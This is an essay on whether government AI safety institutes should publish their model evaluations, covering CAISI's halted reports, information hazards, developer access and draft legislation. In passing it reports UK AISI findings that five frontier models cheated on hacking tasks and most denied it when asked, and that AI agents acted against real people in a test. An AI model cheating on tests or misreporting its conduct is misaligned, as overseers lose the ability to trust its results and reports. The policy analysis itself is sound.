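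ABC News reported that members of Congress, whom it did not name, began asking in August why CAISI's public reports had stopped. It did not describe any answer. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were also criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not produced a single document in response to her oversight requests, or formally replied to any of them in nearly two years, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covered the whole department and did not mention CAISI, so it is better evidence of the department's habits than of the decision about CAISI's reports.

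The new testing framework was just as hard to examine. Rozen noted that when officials said in August that they had finished it, they gave no details of how they would report results. CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. A company considering volunteering its model could presumably ask for the terms in private, but the public could not learn whether they allowed anyone to publish the results.

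Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, tried to find out by suing several federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on 3 September. It also reported the allegation that secrecy might conceal corruption, a suspicion about the documents' contents that nobody has shown to be true.

The government answered quickly, with 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus described the framework as "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Cairncross, who had reportedly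 helped to stop CAISI's reports. Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy might reveal only the withheld rules for the tests, because the dispute is about the framework and not about what testers found in any model.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI had little leadership of its own that could resist. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

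Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials were then asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried on 8 November, did not identify the office. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and the story gave no example of an altered finding. But because the reports were unpublished, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare with an altered one.

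## Whether the reasons for secrecy and for publication hold up

Companies and officials argue that confidentiality protects trade secrets and national security, keeps test questions secret, and avoids helping attackers. Each is a good reason to withhold some information, but none easily justifies withholding a whole report.

### Trade secrets

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of the nonprofit METR employee-like access to its systems. In the announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. A rival could use such details to copy expensive research, and developers would tell testers less if testers could not keep the details secret.

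Protecting trade secrets justifies leaving out how a developer built its model, but it doesn't justify leaving out most test results. A rival can learn very little about how to train a model from a hacking score or a jailbreak's success rate. The joint reports of 2024 included dozens of such figures.

Deciding what to publish is harder when a safety finding is commercially valuable. METR reported in October 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the public version had redactions. Anthropic told a committee of British MPs that the missing material could help other developers move faster. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), accepted this as a reason to withhold the material from the public, but not from Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

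It also matters who decides what counts as a secret. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Those talks concerned private evaluators, not government institutes, but any developer with the final say over redactions could remove an embarrassing result along with a real secret. An institute could avoid this by letting the developer propose redactions but deciding itself which to accept.

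### Findings that could help an attacker

Some true findings are information hazards, meaning that publishing them could help someone cause harm. The clearest examples are the wording of a working jailbreak and detailed answers about a pathogen. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, warns in its guide *What information should AI evaluators share?* that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give attackers instructions to follow.

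An overall success rate is of little use to people who break safeguards, whether for work or as a hobby. They learned little when US AISI and UK AISI reported that known jailbreaks worked on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Anthropic's business customers probably learned more from the report.

Biology is a harder case, because even knowing that a particular model is good at a dangerous task could help someone choose a tool. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes "attention hazards", where publicity itself draws people towards a method of attack. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. But if an institute publishes every reassuring biology result and withholds every alarming one, readers will soon learn that a missing result is an alarming one.

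### Test questions and national security

ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions so that developers can't train models on them. This justifies keeping questions and answers secret, but not scores, because a score gives developers nothing to train on. Withholding questions also prevents outsiders from checking the test, so ISED suggests describing how testers built and validated it and possibly publishing invented examples.

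The national security case is the hardest to assess, because no official has explained the June 2026 halt on the record. The strongest argument would probably be that a hostile government could learn from a report which targets an American model can break into and what level of skill worries the NSA. A test built on secret knowledge of weapons could also reveal some of that knowledge. These are good reasons to classify thresholds, methods and some results, but they do not obviously apply to how well a commercial chatbot refuses harmful requests. The Kimi K3 assessment also showed that officials did not consider all hacking results too dangerous to publish.

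Classification also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the June executive order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and applies it, and that no outside experts are able to notice errors.

### Whether publishing costs an institute its access

Access is voluntary, so a company embarrassed by an institute's published results may not let the institute test its next model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. On this view, a confidential test is better than no test, because the developer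 can still fix what the testers find.

The known cases so far give this argument little support. Anthropic kept working with both institutes after the unflattering Sonnet report, and a year later UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 UK AISI published tests of whether five frontier models cheated on hacking tasks. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In September UK AISI was still publishing unwelcome findings about a new OpenAI model, though that doesn't prove OpenAI had given it early access.

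In a more severe case, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its tests. The disclosure embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, but Anthropic is not known to have cut off the institute's access because of it.

British access did get worse in September 2026, but the known cause was the American government. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), summarising a Politico story, reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British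 Testers* (2026) gave the more specific reason that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither of the officials' reasons concerned what UK AISI published, so publishing less probably would not have protected its access.

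Kelly also wrote that Anthropic had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model. The earlier refusal could have been a reaction to something UK AISI had published, or it could equally have followed from the American policy, if that policy covered every new frontier model.

These cases can't show whether institutes lose access by publishing. The institutes may have kept their access by softening or dropping their worst findings, and outsiders see only what they published. A developer can also punish an institute without refusing it access, for example by giving it less time or withholding the version of the model without safeguards. CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026 after publishing almost nothing about American models, while UK AISI published more and also kept testing. Comparing the two doesn't help much either, because American companies have reasons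 to please their own government that are unrelated to publication.

Anthropic has also said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. A company that accepts publication by a nonprofit with employee-like access could probably accept it from a government too.

### What outsiders gain from a report

Publication lets outsiders check the tests. For example, readers of the o1 report could see weaknesses in the tests that made small differences in scores unreliable. Fewer people could have noticed these weaknesses if the report had been confidential.

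Publication also means the developer no longer decides alone which findings the public sees, as OpenAI did until the institutes published their test results on o1.

It is less clear whether publication makes developers act on the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). It also found that 40 of 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, but only one of these led to binding action.

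The 86% would include companies that fixed a flaw quietly or without crediting the testers, so it is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. Still, these numbers give little reason to expect a published report to force a visible fix. If institutes retested models and published the results, outsiders could at least tell quiet repairs from inaction.

Another argument for publication is that it exposes the kind of political pressure critics feared when CAISI moved closer to the White House. Occasional reports offer little protection, because officials can edit them before release or approve only those that suit them. A commitment to report on every tested model by a fixed date would protect better, because a missing report would be obvious.

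### Approval, early results and developers' own disclosures

One worry about publishing is that people will read a government report as a seal of approval. The institutes' disclaimers address this only partly, since many people will see only a headline. But secrecy may make the problem worse, because a developer can announce that a government institute tested its model, as Anthropic did for Sonnet, and readers may assume the model passed.

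Preliminary results can mislead. The Center for AI Policy, for instance, overstated the significance of Sonnet's results on DNA and protein sequences. ISED's remedy is to publish a confidence interval with each score, the range expected if testers had used a different set of similar questions. Confidence intervals don't help when testers use a different version from the public one, so a report also needs to say exactly what they tested.

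Developers' own disclosures are a more serious alternative to government reports, especially now that some rules require outside checks. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. These rules could make company documents much more reliable. But a compliance audit may show that a company followed its procedures without showing how easily someone can jailbreak its latest model. Under the Illinois law, the company also chooses its own auditor. A government institute can give a second opinion.

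### The comparison with crash tests

ABC News contrasted AI testing with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. The comparison supports publishing results that help people choose a product, but it is a weaker argument for publishing test methods. A working jailbreak might help people hurt others, while few people could use crash data that way. A developer that trains on leaked test questions may also improve only its model's score, whereas a carmaker that designs for a known crash test usually has to make the car stronger in that kind of crash.

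The administration also has standards to test against and can examine a car that anyone can buy. AI institutes have no agreed passing score, and they depend on the developer for access before release. The two cases are more alike once a model is on sale, because an institute can then test the same product that everyone else can buy.

### Publishing part of a finding

Partial publication can meet most of the objections above. ISED's guide starts from a presumption of transparency and sets out five things every evaluator should report:

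- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the model or system tested, and its settings
- the limits and uncertainty of the results
- any conflicts of interest

The last item would be useful for government reports. It could include whether the developer had a right to edit the text.

ISED then distinguishes between the public, the developer, and trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes. It says testers could securely send jailbreak methods to members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the two institutes' governments and Canada's.

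Suppose an institute tests a hypothetical model, Alder, before its release. It asks 100 private questions about a laboratory technique that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Human experts average 50 correct answers. Alder gets 62 right with safeguards off and only 2 with them on, but a new jailbreak raises the second score to 58. ISED's approach would divide these results roughly as follows.

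| Information | Public | Partner institutes | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, general field, type of test and limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alder's name and the three scores | Yes, unless they would help an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| The technique and the virus | No | Vetted staff only | Yes |
| The wording of the jailbreak | No | Yes, sent securely | Yes |
| The 100 questions | No | Vetted staff who need them | Preferably not |

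All three scores matter because the 2 shows what an ordinary user could get from Alder, the 58 what a determined user could get, and the 62 what someone might get from a stolen copy without safeguards. Publishing only the 2 would make Alder look safe, while publishing only the 62 would lead readers to overestimate what the public version offers most people. With 100 questions, the 95% interval around 62 runs from about 52 to 71, so Alder probably beat the experts' average, but perhaps not by much.

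The Frontier Model Forum would probably release less. Its public tier normally includes the models tested, the main findings and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. But if a model crosses a danger threshold, testers may publish little more than an overall risk level. The Forum would tell trusted experts that some model had an exploitable weakness, but would normally share the model's name and the method only with those directly responsible, such as the developer and relevant government agencies.

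The Forum's advice on Alder's name is also unclear. It favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help fix it, but advises against publishing the name if the model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both pieces of advice would apply to Alder after its release. The rules would also cover models made by the Forum's member companies, so those companies have an interest in the answer.

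Delaying publication could settle part of this. The institute could publish the jailbreak result once the developer had blocked the attack and the testers had confirmed the fix. The Forum suggests publishing after a repair or after a set period, such as 12 months. A deadline would stop a developer from keeping a finding secret by never fixing the flaw, but it might also reveal a flaw that attackers could still exploit. And 12 months is a long time for customers to wait, given that Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in about ten months.

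When an institute leaves something out of a report, it can mark the gap and give the reason. Even a short label such as "attack method" or "private test questions" would have helped readers judge UK AISI's unexplained omission of its biology results in 2024.

### What proposed laws would require

The leading proposal in Congress would let the American institute publish its evaluations but would not require it to. A 16 June draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the institute into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director "may" publish any evaluation, as the director determines appropriate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June, according to the House record. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal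 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The wording would give firmer legal footing to a director who wanted to publish. It probably would not have prevented the halt in June, because a director under pressure could decide that publication was not appropriate. The commerce secretary would oversee the director's appointment, and the draft does not protect the director from being dismissed for publishing an unwelcome result.

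The confidentiality clause could restrict publication further. The institute would need a developer's consent to publish any information the developer had provided for the institute's work, and that information would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The draft doesn't specify whether this covers results that government staff produce by testing a model the developer lent them. If it does, developers could veto pre-deployment reports. Otherwise, the institute could publish its scores and leave out only what the developer had told it. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence stating that the institute's own results are not developer information.

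The draft also requires an annual report to Congress comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries, but it doesn't require results for individual models. The draft would let the institute share information with its counterparts in friendly countries. That could allow some checking to continue when officials block publication, provided the foreign institute was free to publish.

A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also put the institute into law. It could override several state laws that impose duties on AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If it removed disclosure duties without requiring government reports, the public could have less information than before.

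The Federation of American Scientists recommends two changes to the classified testing process, neither of which would require anyone to publish a model's test results. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, which would not depend on money from developers and could catch mistakes that the NSA missed. Second, NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, so companies would know how to qualify.
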